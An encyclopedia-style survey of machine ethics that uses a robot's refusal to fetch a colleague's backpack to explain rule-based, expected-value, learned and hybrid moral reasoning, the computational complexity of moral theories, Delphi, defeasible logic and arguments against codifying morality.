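# Automated moral reasoning and the reasons a machine gives for refusing a command

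## What automated moral reasoning is asked to do

Automated moral reasoning is the attempt to have a computer or robot work out whether an action is permissible, and act on the answer. Machine ethics, the research field that pursues it, lies between artificial intelligence and moral philosophy. *Automating Moral Reasoning* (Slavkovik, 2022) describes ordinary decision-making as four steps: identify the problem, evaluate the relevant objectives and preferences, work out the options and constraints, and choose. Moral decision-making follows the same steps, but the agent must also consider other people's objectives, preferences and constraints.

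Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, give an example that contains most of the difficulties. Alice has forgotten her computer. She tells Pepper, a humanoid robot, to bring her Bob's backpack, because she might be able to guess the password to his laptop. Fetching the backpack would be wrong because it would help Alice break into the laptop, and Pepper's arm motors are also too weak to carry it. Pepper could give the moral reason for refusing, the mechanical reason, or both. If it gives only the moral reason, Alice may conclude that it can carry backpacks. If it gives only the mechanical reason, she may conclude that Pepper sees nothing wrong with the plan and that a stronger robot would have helped. Giving both takes longer and may make the break-in seem less serious than it is.

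Pepper needs answers to several other questions before it gets to the wording:

- Which norm applies? Taking Bob's property and getting into his computer are separate wrongs, and Alice's instruction also carries some weight with a robot built to help people.
- How serious is the breach?
- Would fetching the backpack cause the harm, given that Alice still has to guess the password?
- Would Pepper intend the break-in, or only foresee it while aiming to obey Alice?
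- Who would deserve the blame: Alice, Pepper, or the people who built and deployed Pepper?
- What should Pepper tell Alice?

According to the handbook chapter *Computational Approaches to Morality* (2023), most computational work on morality concerns moral decisions, and much of it uses rules in formal logic. There are fewer models of blame, partly because blame depends on reasoning about causes, what would have happened otherwise, and other people's minds. Moral communication, which includes the wording of a refusal, is among the least studied topics.

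### Norms, verdicts and rationales

A norm is a rule or expectation about what an agent must, may or must not do in given circumstances. The norms "do not take other people's belongings without their consent" and "carry out your user's instructions" conflict in the backpack case.

Moral reasoning produces a verdict, which may be permitted, forbidden, required, or a degree of one of these. The rationale is the considerations on which the verdict is based. For Pepper, the verdict would be "forbidden", and the rationale would be that the backpack belongs to Bob, that he has not agreed to lend it, and that Alice wants it so she can get into his laptop. A verdict can be right even if its rationale is poor. For example, a robot with a rule against carrying any bag would correctly leave Bob's backpack alone, but it would also refuse to carry Alice's own.

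The rationale matters most when a machine refuses a command. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that enabling a machine to refuse is pointless unless it can also give considered reasons. The justification they ask for must show why the machine made its decision and why it could not have made a different one.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

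*The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (Moor, 2006) distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, and the field still uses its terms. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose operation has morally significant effects. Moor's later article, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, gives the example of a digital watch that helps its owner to be on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount or an aircraft that warns the pilot that the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even where principles conflict. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor recommended that researchers aim for explicit agents.

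An implicit version of Pepper might have a fixed list of things it may carry that omits backpacks. It would never bring Alice the backpack, but it would bring her Bob's laptop if laptops were on the list. An explicit version would represent ownership, consent and Alice's purpose, and derive its verdict from them.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, accepts that the difference between the two kinds may sometimes be a matter of degree, and Slavkovik points out that nobody can tell which kind a machine is without access to its programming. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, rejects the scheme and argues that Moor's weaker kinds are not agents at all. Much of the engineering can go ahead without settling that dispute. Moor makes a comparison with chess programs, which lack consciousness but still play well because they receive adequate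 information about the game and process it well. He also adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means describing a complex system in terms of beliefs and goals because that description predicts its behavior. On that reading, a claim about what Pepper "intends" does not commit anyone to a view about its inner life.

The main argument for explicit agents is that designers cannot foresee every situation. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz imagines a robot vacuum cleaner that starts moving while a cat is sitting on it. The cat jumps off in fright and sprains its ankle, and the robot's built-in precautions do not prevent this. Scheutz then considers the obvious repairs. Suppose the robot has the rule "in situation S, do A", and A is wrong in S. The designer can add a list of impermissible actions for the robot to check first.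 The robot may now do nothing, which can also be wrong, so the designer adds inaction to the list and has the robot choose the best action that remains. But in some situations every option is on the list, and the rule gives no result. The robot could then choose the action with the highest utility for its own task, but that utility need not reflect how much harm the action does. Scheutz concludes that the robot needs explicit representations of norms, principles and values. He admits that it is still unclear what human moral competence consists of, so his argument shows the problems with simple repairs more clearly than it shows what should replace them.

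### The families of method

*Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), divides methods of making ethical decisions into three kinds. Top-down methods usually start from stated rules or an assessment of consequences, bottom-up methods learn from examples or experience, and hybrids combine the two. The first two groups below are top-down. Learning from human judgements is bottom-up, and language models can be either.

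Some systems reason with rules written in a formal logic. The system takes in a set of norms and a description of the situation, both written as logical statements, and puts out a verdict with the steps that led to it. Pepper's input would include "Bob owns the backpack", "Bob has not consented" and "Alice plans to open Bob's laptop". Its output would be "forbidden", plus the prohibition that fetching would break. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the first implementation to Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech, who designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. The governor intercepted proposed lethal actions, collected evidence about the situation in logical form, and vetoed any action that violated a prohibition or left an obligation unfulfilled. A later system, Ethan, ranked plans for unmanned aircraft by the ethical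 principles they violated. Its developers used model checking, an automated way of proving that a program has a given property, to confirm that Ethan chose a plan that violated a principle only when all the other plans were worse. Such proofs are an advantage of the approach, but they assume that the input is correct. Arkin's case studies assumed accurate information about targets, and someone or something would likewise have to tell Pepper what Alice is planning.

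Maximising expected value. The system takes in the available actions, the possible outcomes of each, the probability of each outcome and a number for how good or bad it is. It puts out the action with the highest total:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here a is an action, o an outcome, P the probability of that outcome given the action, and V its value. As an invented example for Pepper, let Alice's satisfaction at getting the backpack count as 2, a break-in as −40, and a refusal as 0. If Alice has a one in ten chance of guessing the password, fetching scores 2 − 4 = −2 and Pepper refuses. If she has a one in fifty chance, fetching scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and Pepper brings her the backpack. It seems odd for the verdict to depend on how good Alice is at guessing passwords. Scheutz objects more generally that some moral principles hold whatever the result of the calculation. Among working systems,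 the "consequence engine" of Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Lab comes close to this approach. It simulates the movements of the robot and the people around it, then scores each option by a weighted sum of how near the people and the robot come to danger and how near the robot gets to its goal. Dennis and Fisher observe that simulation suits physical safety much better than privacy or human autonomy, and Bob's laptop is a matter of privacy.

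Some systems learn from cases that people have already judged, then give a verdict on a new one. GenEth, by Anderson and Anderson, learned from the decisions of professional ethicists. It compares two actions by scoring each on ethical features, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and subtracting one set of scores from the other. The learned principle divides the space of possible differences into regions, each with a preferred action. For Pepper, fetching might score better than refusing on honouring commitments and far worse on minimising harm, and the learned boundaries would determine which difference counts for more. GenEth can report the scores and the principle behind a choice, so a learned system need not be opaque. Other systems learn by trial and error from a reward signal, so someone has to decide what earns a reward. Slavkovik adds that good examples of right and wrong are scarce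 and costly to produce, and that a system may learn something its makers did not want. Microsoft had to take down its chatbot Tay after it learned from Twitter users to post offensive messages.

A language model, a system trained on text to produce text, takes in Alice's request in her own words, along with any instructions from its developers, and produces a reply that can contain both a verdict and a reason. Nobody has to translate the backpack case into logic first. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, describe two ways to influence the reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer without anyone stating a moral principle. With a written specification, developers give the model rules in ordinary language, such as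 a rule to protect people's privacy. A written specification presupposes that the model can reason from a general rule to a particular case, while human feedback may do no more than put a "safety wrapper" on the model. With either method, Pepper could give a fluent reason that had little to do with what produced its verdict, and detecting this takes separate tests.

Hybrid systems take in both stated principles and data or experience, and use both to produce an action or verdict. Tennant and colleagues argue for hybrids because rules are easy to inspect but leave gaps and contradict one another, while learning adapts to new situations but comes without guarantees. Two of their examples are a learning agent whose reward includes a term based on a moral theory and one that must stay within fixed safety constraints. A hybrid Pepper might use a language model to turn Alice's sentence into statements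 about ownership, consent and purpose, and then apply an explicit rule to them. It would have a definite norm to cite when it refused, though misreading the sentence would still lead to the wrong verdict.

### Practical and philosophical obstacles

Critics of these methods complain about scale, context and rationale. Scale is a problem because the work grows with the number of actions, people, norms and future events that a system has to consider, and some formal results limit how much clever programming can help. The first version of the Bristol consequence engine evaluated every possible action on a simplified map of its surroundings, but the second, on a different robot, evaluated only a sample. A system may also have little time, since a robot that has to prevent a collision cannot deliberate for a minute.

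The complaint about context is that a verdict should change when, and only when, a morally relevant fact changes. Pepper could help Alice if Bob had asked her to collect his backpack, but the colour of the backpack should make no difference. A system needs a lot of everyday knowledge to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and Moor thought the lack of it was probably the most serious objection to robot ethics. He was writing in 2007, before today's language models, and tests of those models now provide evidence about how far the objection still holds.

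The lack of a usable rationale is a problem even when the verdict is correct. Dennis and Fisher remark that people put up with a satnav that picks a strange route without explanation, but are less likely to accept an unexplained violation of their privacy. Because people disagree about ethics, Moor considered it more credible to judge a robot by its justifications than by how often its decisions match human ones, but a system that returns only a verdict cannot be tested this way.

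Dennis and Fisher separate these engineering problems from the unresolved philosophical questions of what morality is, which values matter most, and how to decide between competing rules. They think implementation would remain hard even if philosophers settled those questions. A machine would still have to weigh several ethical features at once and gather very different kinds of evidence, often in real time, and people would have to be able to inspect and verify how it did so. Tennant and colleagues likewise leave open which values a machine should have and treat the values as interchangeable parts.

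The backpack case suits this division of labour because the main moral theories would normally give the same verdict. Deontological theories judge an action by rules and duties, and Pepper would be helping to take Bob's property without his consent. Consequentialist theories judge it by its results, which are likely to be bad for Bob, especially if robots routinely fetch other people's bags. Virtue theories judge it by what a person of good character would do, and an honest assistant would not help. An engineer can therefore work on getting Pepper to classify the action as forbidden without choosing among the theories.

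The separation is incomplete, however. Someone still has to choose the −40 in the expected-value sum, or the people whose judgements a learning system copies. Dennis and Fisher concede that deciding what counts as a single ethical feature is partly a philosophical question. GenEth's robot study used both "maintain readiness", which mostly concerned battery charge, and "maximise good" as features. The dispute also returns when Alice asks Pepper why it refused, because Bob's lack of consent, the likely harm and the dishonesty of the plan are three different answers.

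## Why moral reasoning is hard to scale

The complaint that machine ethics does not scale covers both the computation a system needs to reach a verdict from its norms and facts, and the human labour of supplying those norms and facts. A designer can often reduce one by increasing the other. For example, a robot with a long enough list of ready-made verdicts hardly has to compute anything, but somebody has to write the list.

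### Tractable and intractable problems

Suppose Pepper works as a care assistant and has 30 tasks it could do for a patient this afternoon. It can do or skip each one, which gives 2^30 possible plans, or about 1.07 billion. At one plan per second, Pepper would need 34 years to evaluate them all. Hardware that evaluates a billion plans per second would need only about a second for 30 tasks, but it would still need 37 years for 60 tasks and 39 billion years for 90.

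Pepper could avoid the search if the tasks didn't affect one another. It would rate each task separately and do the ones that help, which would take 30 ratings. But reminding the patient to take a sedative and reminding her to drive to her appointment may each be good, while doing both is dangerous. Order also matters, because the sedative is harmless if she takes it after the drive. Ten tasks give 1,023 possible plans if order is ignored and 9,864,100 if it is included.

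Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. A problem is tractable if the steps grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ ("polynomial time"). It is intractable if they grow faster, as 2^n does. Theorists sort problems into classes:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is hard. In co-NP, the same holds for a "no".
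- PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains those that a computer can solve in exponential time.
- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input.

A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution, but nobody has proved it.

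### What each moral theory requires a machine to compute

Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, applies these classes to the three main families of moral theory. He turns each into well-defined problems and asks how the computation needed for an exact solution grows with problem size. He does not ask which theory is correct.

Stenseke treats consequentialism as the problem of predicting outcomes and choosing the best. The analysis first assumes that the machine can consult an oracle that instantly reports how good the outcome of any action or plan would be. Finding the best of n single actions then takes n queries. Finding the best plan takes about n² queries if plans have at most two actions, and about 2^n if they can be any length, with factorial growth if order matters. Even with perfect predictions, the search can therefore become impractical as the number of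 actions grows.

Without the oracle, the machine also has to work out what is likely to happen. One standard tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. Stenseke draws one for the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one. His network has eight variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining and whether the station staff are stressed. The calculation is tractable if the variables form a simple chain, but for networks of arbitrary shape, computing an exact probability is NP-hard, and so is approximating one with guaranteed accuracy.

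The real world also changes, and the machine can observe only part of it. Researchers model this with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent tracks the probability of each possible state of the world and chooses actions based on their expected future reward. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete for a finite number of future steps. It is undecidable for an infinite number, which is a problem for a moral theory that counts all future consequences.

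Deontology seems to require less computation, because a machine with the rule "in situation X, do Y" can look up the answer in a single step. Stenseke points out that this works only if the machine can recognise X and if Y is right in every instance of X. He then considers rules that contain their own test, such as the Golden Rule. A machine that checks n actions against its own p preferences needs about n × p steps. But a judge who followed this rule could never send anyone to prison, since he would not want to go there himself. Checking the preferences of o other people takes n × p × o steps, which is still tractable, but the machine has to know what all of them want.

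Choosing rules meant to work for everyone at once is a problem in game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Every finite game has at least one, but finding the one with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. The problem gets harder if the machine also models what people believe about one another's beliefs. With four models at each of four levels of belief, it has to solve 256 partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs).

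Machines that follow rules written in formal logic need more computation as the logic becomes more expressive. Deciding whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be true is NP-complete. The same problem is typically PSPACE-complete for logics that add necessity, time or obligation, and EXPTIME-complete for a logic that describes what programs do. Governatori and colleagues designed a tractable logic of obligation and permission, but it can express only simple statements. Even a question such as "is there an action that violates none of my obligations?" may need a more expressive logic that requires more computation.

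Stenseke treats virtue ethics as a learning problem, since people develop character through experience. A trained neural network can reach a verdict quickly, so most of the effort goes into the examples and the training. Thirty yes-or-no features allow about 1.07 billion possible situations. To generalize from the examples it has seen, a learner has to assume that similar cases deserve similar verdicts. That assumption can fail, and the examples may be unrepresentative. Training can also be intractable. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether a neural network with only three nodes can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete.

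Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He also argues that the amount of computation deontology requires depends on which version the machine has to follow, so he rejects the common view that it is simply the less demanding theory.

### Judging a whole plan

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) studies a narrower problem, in which a planning program has already produced a sequence of actions and the machine only has to judge whether the sequence is permissible. Judging each action separately would give wrong results. A utilitarian machine that did this, for instance, would reject a step that temporarily makes things worse, even if a later step more than made up for it.

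Their model describes the starting situation, the goal, the effects of each action, and events that happen by themselves, such as the trolley rolling on. It also assigns a number to each action and each fact to show how good or bad it is. The cost of judging a plan then depends on the moral principle:

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Cost of judging it |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | it contains no intrinsically bad action | Linear in the length of the plan |
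| Do no harm | leaving out some of its actions would not have avoided any harm present at the end | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm present at the end was a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it passes the deontological and instrumental-harm tests, aims at something good and nothing bad, and has a positive total result | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | no reachable state is better than the one it leads to | PSPACE-complete |
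| Asimovian | no alternative plan would have avoided any harm present at the end | PSPACE-complete |

The two principles at the bottom are hard to compute because the machine has to consider everything it could have done instead of the plan. The co-NP results are more surprising, since those tests concern only the plan itself. They are hard because actions can back each other up. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle, and the goal is to make an object visible. Removing the light from either source alone leaves the object visible, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that the light was not a means to the goal. Removing every occurrence of an effect does not work in general either. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the lamp's final state unchanged, while removing one changes it. The machine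 may therefore have to test every combination, and a plan with 30 actions has 2^30 of them.

Under the do-no-harm principle, a refusal may be easier to justify than a decision to go ahead. A machine can show that a plan is impermissible by naming the harm and the actions to leave out, and anyone can check this by rerunning the plan without those actions. In general, there is no comparably short proof that a plan is permissible unless NP and co-NP are equal.

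The deontological test takes little computation because the programmer has already assigned numbers that mark pushing a man off a bridge as bad and pulling a lever as neutral, and the machine looks up these values. Stenseke and Balkenius point out in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* that an earlier analysis by Reynolds gave deontology an exponential worst case. These results apply to a particular formal version of a theory, and other versions may need much more or much less computation.

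These figures all apply to judging an existing plan. Producing a permissible plan is a separate task, and *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018) evaluates several approaches to it for the do-no-harm principle.

### From worst-case hardness to practical limits

Machines may still be able to reason about morality. Stenseke claims only that they cannot do it perfectly, and he allows that AI may do better than people at a range of ethical tasks.

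Worst-case results describe the hardest inputs of each size, but real inputs may be small or well structured. With four possible actions, a consequentialist machine has only 15 plans to compare, or 64 if order matters. Engineers who verify computer chips routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems because those instances have patterns that software can exploit. Some Bayesian calculations also become tractable if the network is nearly tree-shaped. But a designer who simplifies the network to make it tractable may remove a link that matters, such as the one between the sedative and the drive.

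A machine can also accept a plan that is good enough. Stenseke and Balkenius tested this in a simulation with ten situations, in which each action had a random value between −40 and +40 that the program learned by trying it. One program tried every action and then compared all the results each time it had to choose. A second repeated any action with a positive value, which was much faster but often missed the best one. A third also tried every action but stored the best one as a rule, and it matched the first program's results with about one-twentieth of the computation. But the environment was very simple, and its situations never changed. Trying every action once would also be dangerous for a robot if one of those actions could be catastrophic.

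Approximation also raises the question of how far a moral decision may fall short of the best one. Many philosophers would answer that morality requires only permissible actions, not the best possible ones. This reduces the need to optimise, but the do-no-harm principle is a test of permissibility, and applying it is still co-NP-complete. Some problems are also hard to approximate. Stenseke's example is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may get up to mischief. In the general version of this problem, even deciding whether the best achievable reward is above zero is PSPACE-hard.

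People face the same limits. Stenseke cites research on strategic games which found that players think, on average, only about one and a half steps ahead about what others will do. If intractability disqualified machines from moral reasoning, it would disqualify humans too. Limited resources can even lead to better behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. If perfectly rational players know how many rounds they will play, they defect in every round. Neyman showed that cooperation can become stable if the players' memories are too small to count the rounds.

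Limits on how many plans a machine can compare restrict the reasons it can truthfully give for refusing. Slavkovik and colleagues want a machine that refuses a command to show why it could not have decided differently. If the robot Pepper has compared 10,000 plans out of a billion, it can claim that it found no better plan, but not that none existed. It can also name a norm that the command would break, often without a search.

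### The argument from the halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, argues for a stronger conclusion. His argument rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Passamonti applies this to machines that infer their moral principles from data:

1. A machine can treat a moral question as a computation. Given an action x, it determines whether x has some moral property, such as being permissible, and whether x is consistent with the machine's earlier commitments.
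2. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in all circumstances and within the time available. An agent that continues with its old plan because it has not finished calculating is not acting morally.
3. Artificial agents are Turing machines, the idealised computers to which the halting result applies.
4. Nobody can inspect principles learned from data well enough to know how the machine will behave in new situations.
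5. So no "Moral Checking Machine" can guarantee in advance that the agent will reach a decision.
6. So the agent is not a moral agent.

He illustrates this with a military drone on its way to bomb enemy aircraft. It is committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. Civilians then gather near the target, and the drone has to decide whether to abort. If its calculation never ends, it will carry out the strike without having decided to.

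Step 5 does not follow. Turing proved that no single method can determine whether every program stops, but it is often easy to prove that a particular program does. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each input, so it always finishes, even if nobody understands why it gives the output it does. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and its developers can make sure it stops by capping the length. Premise 4 may be true of what a learned system will decide, but it does not show that we must be uncertain whether the system will finish. The worry applies better to some systems with hand-written rules, because a program that searches for proofs in a rich enough logic can run forever. Passamonti leaves open how far his argument extends to such systems.

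Designers can set a deadline even for a calculation that might run forever. The drone could deliberate for two seconds and abort if it has no answer by then. Passamonti does not consider this option, and his drone strikes only because its design makes striking the default. Although he could reply that a timeout is not a decision, a designer can choose the default for moral reasons, and a machine could choose its own before the mission starts.

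Bounded deliberation therefore avoids the halting argument, but it does not guarantee a good decision. Some situations have no safe default. For example, if an ambulance stops whenever it is unsure, the patient may die. The practical problem is tractability, or how good an answer the machine can find before the deadline. Even a calculation that is certain to finish would not help the drone if it took a thousand years.

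Passamonti also assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision, but people sometimes freeze, and nobody can prove in advance that a particular person won't. He accepts that many of the drone's decisions would be computable. If moral agency requires certainty in every case, humans may not qualify either.

### The labour of supplying norms and facts

Fast computation does not help if the machine lacks the right inputs. Lindner and colleagues' model of the trolley problem has four variables, two actions and ten moral values, all written by hand, and it covers one decision about one lever. They also leave the modeller to ensure, where desirable, that an action's value fits the values of its effects, and to record any harm that occurs along the way but disappears before the end.

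Builders of expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists, met the same difficulty in the 1980s and called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Moral norms make it worse. A short norm may need a long translation. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions, but a robot in a classroom could harm a child in many ways. Norms also conflict. A set of 100 norms has 4,950 pairs, and a designer may have to decide which norm takes priority in each pair and under what conditions.

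Stenseke argues that legal rules depend on people who already understand what the rules are about, and on lawyers and courts to interpret them in difficult cases. Human law is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a manageable set of rules can govern a complicated society. Legislators sometimes leave a law vague on purpose so that later decisions can give it meaning, but a robot in a patient's home cannot wait for a court ruling.

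Designers can elicit norms from other people rather than write their own. They may ask experts for principles, but the answers tend to be too general to apply directly. Asking whether an action is acceptable in a particular case is usually easier, but the designer then needs many cases and a way to generalise from them. GenEth used this approach, but people still had to choose its ethical features and score each action on them.

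### Learning norms from data

Delphi was an early attempt to do without hand-made features. Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released it in October 2021. They trained an existing language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million examples of moral judgements. The examples came from five earlier data sets, which drew on sources including Reddit posts and advice columns. Crowd workers had supplied many of the judgements. A user could type a situation in ordinary English and receive a short verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay".

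The results showed that this approach could save a lot of labour. Delphi judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save your child was okay, and that killing one to please your child was wrong, although nobody had written a rule about bears. In the first version of the paper, human evaluators accepted about 92 per cent of Delphi's answers on test cases. They accepted about 52 per cent of the answers from GPT-3, a general language model of the time, which had been given no special training.

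Delphi's failures became public almost at once. Users found that it would approve of genocide if they added that the genocide would make everybody happy. It also rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. The developers revised the system and added warnings that it was a research prototype. They acknowledged that its judgements mainly reflected American society. Critics questioned whether anyone should treat the average opinion of crowd workers as a moral standard. Delphi also gave verdicts without reasons, so users could not tell which consideration had led to a bad answer.

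General language models have since made a dedicated collection of judgements less necessary, because their training text already contains advice, arguments, laws and stories. Such a model can identify facts that may matter in a case nobody anticipated and, unlike Delphi, give a reason for its verdict. The amount of computing is also predictable, because the model does a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces. However, it answers without searching all the alternatives, so it has not solved the intractable problems described above, and its answer is not guaranteed to be the best.

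Work on automated moral reasoning has largely shifted from writing norms to checking verdicts. An inspector can read hand-written rules, but nobody can list all the norms that a language model applies, so evaluators have to test it on examples. If 30 yes-or-no features can matter, even a million test cases cover less than 0.1 per cent of the possible situations. Evaluators may also have to test each situation in several wordings, because rephrasing alone can change a model's verdict.

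## How context changes a moral verdict

A machine that judges a case correctly may go wrong when a single detail changes. Context-sensitivity requires both responsiveness, which means changing the verdict when a relevant fact changes, and stability, which means keeping it when only irrelevant facts change.

The backpack case can test both responsiveness and stability. Pepper should fetch the backpack if Bob has asked for it and Alice has no plans for his laptop. If the original story changes only in that Alice sounds upset, Pepper should still refuse, because her mood doesn't change who owns the backpack or why she wants it. A designer has to measure both properties, because a robot that refuses every request is perfectly stable but not responsive at all.

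An irrelevant fact can still be evidence of a relevant one. If Alice sounds upset because she is having an asthma attack, and Bob keeps an inhaler in his backpack, Pepper should fetch it at once. The verdict changes because of her medical need, and her tone matters only as evidence of that need. This complicates experiments on context, because a system that responds to a change of tone may be making a mistake or drawing a reasonable inference.

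People tie most of their norms to particular settings. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) reports a study in which people named the norms for everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95 per cent of those norms were specific to the scene. A machine could identify the kind of scene it is in and apply the norms for it. It could also detect single features, such as somebody else's phone on a table, and use the combination of features to select the right norms. Either way, it has to recognise relations, such as who is doing what to whom and in which role, which the paper describes as beyond the ability of machines in 2019.

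### Rules with exceptions

"Do not fetch other people's belongings" is a sensible rule for Pepper, but it has exceptions. In classical logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion. If the rule is strict and the backpack is Bob's, fetching it is forbidden, and it remains forbidden even after Pepper learns that Bob has asked for it. A designer could write every exception into the rule, but Pepper would then have to establish that none applied before reaching a verdict.

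A defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless a stronger rule defeats it. The philosopher Donald Nute developed a logic of such rules in the 1980s, and three of them are enough for the backpack:

- R1: If an item belongs to someone else, fetching it is forbidden.
- R2: If the owner has asked the user to fetch the item, fetching it is permitted. R2 overrides R1.
- R3: If the user plans to use the item to wrong its owner, fetching it is forbidden. R3 overrides R2.

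Pepper first finds every rule whose condition is true. A verdict stands if one of these rules supports it and each rule that opposes it is overridden by a stronger one.

| Facts that Pepper has | Rules that apply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The backpack is Bob's | R1 | Forbidden |
| The same, and Bob has asked Alice to fetch it | R1, R2 | Permitted |
| The same, and Alice plans to get into his laptop on the way | R1, R2, R3 | Forbidden |
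| The same, and Alice sounds upset | R1, R2, R3 | Forbidden |

R2 is an exception to R1, and R3 is an exception to that exception. Bob wanted his backpack back, but he never agreed to let Alice into his laptop. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that for a basic form of defeasible logic, the time needed for reasoning grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set.

Someone still has to decide which rule overrides which. A common policy is to prefer the more specific rule, but that does not settle every conflict. If the designer adds a rule that permits fetching an item in a medical emergency and forgets to rank it against R3, neither rule overrides the other. A cautious system then gives no verdict, even if the person who needs the inhaler is also the person who wants to read Bob's files.

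The last row of the table shows an advantage of rules. No rule mentions Alice's mood, so her mood cannot affect the verdict. But a relevant fact that no rule mentions has no effect either. If Pepper's designer had never thought of emergencies, Pepper would leave the inhaler in the backpack.

### The argument that nobody can write the rules down

Some philosophers think that this gap can never be closed. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, applies to machines an argument that John McDowell, Martha Nussbaum and Stuart Hampshire developed from Aristotle. It has six steps:

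1. A morally competent system reliably chooses an acceptable action, in new situations as well as familiar ones.
2. To do that, it has to recognise which features of a situation matter and in what way.
3. A system with fixed rules recognises only the types of feature that its rules mention, and a finite set of rules mentions a finite number of types.
4. Some of the features that matter are unique and do not fall under any repeatable type.
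5. So every finite set of rules leaves out something relevant and will sometimes give the wrong verdict.
6. So a system that only follows fixed rules is not fully competent.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. Nussbaum's example is friendship. A good friend responds to the other person's particular needs and to their shared history, which no other friendship has. Hampshire makes the broader claim that no general description can capture everything a person faces in a situation. McDowell thinks that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would eventually seem wrong in some case.

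Graff gives the example of a care robot whose elderly patient refuses his medicine. The robot has a rule to alert the family if missing the medicine could be fatal. Whether it should depends on if the patient can still make his own decisions and if his relatives are caring or overbearing. The designer could restrict the rule to families who are "appropriately concerned", but the robot then needs rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show through their tone of voice, how often they visit and countless other things. Defeasible rules have the same problem because an exception such as R2 also refers to a type of feature.

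Generalists, who hold that morality rests on general principles, can reply that a unique history may matter for reasons that could apply to other cases. Perhaps only one person sat with you in hospital in a particular week, but "she helped me when I was ill" could be true of many people. Two situations could hardly differ only in what is right, so whenever the verdicts differ, the facts must differ too, and that difference could in principle occur again. In 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith added that people learn words such as "fair" from a limited number of cases and then agree about many new ones, which would be mysterious if the cases had no pattern in common.

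McDowell answers that the pattern may be visible only to someone who already shares the concerns behind the word. There is also a practical problem for the generalist, because a pattern can exist and still be too long for anyone to write down. The generalist's reply therefore casts doubt on step 4 but does not give a designer a usable list of rules. W. D. Ross, a generalist, offered a short list of duties and relied on judgement to decide which one takes priority in a particular case.

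The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. Graff accepts that people make moral mistakes too. He replies that we can correct a person by pointing out what she overlooked, whereas a designer can correct a rule system only by adding another rule, which doesn't make the system more sensitive in general. That seems too strong, because a well-chosen exception corrects a whole class of cases, and courts improve the law in a similar way. Graff also concedes that rule-based machines may work in limited areas of public life where decisions should be impersonal, such as sharing out scarce treatment after a disaster, but he would not use them where officials need discretion. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019, partly because they relied on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to consider individual cases.

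### Whether the argument applies to systems that learn

Some learning systems still depend on a fixed list of features. GenEth, for example, could not respond to anything missing from its list, so the codification argument applies to it directly. The argument as it stands does not apply to a neural network, which can form its own features from raw input without an explicit rule for each.

Graff takes a separate argument about these systems from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Any finite set of examples can be continued in indefinitely many ways. Humans tend to continue them in the same way because they share a biology and an upbringing, and a network shares neither. His care robot learns from examples to stop a patient with a gluten allergy from buying bread. If it has learned to react to the shape of bread rather than the danger of gluten, it will also stop him from buying a gluten-free loaf. Image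 classifiers make comparable errors, such as labelling a panda a gibbon after a barely visible change to the picture.

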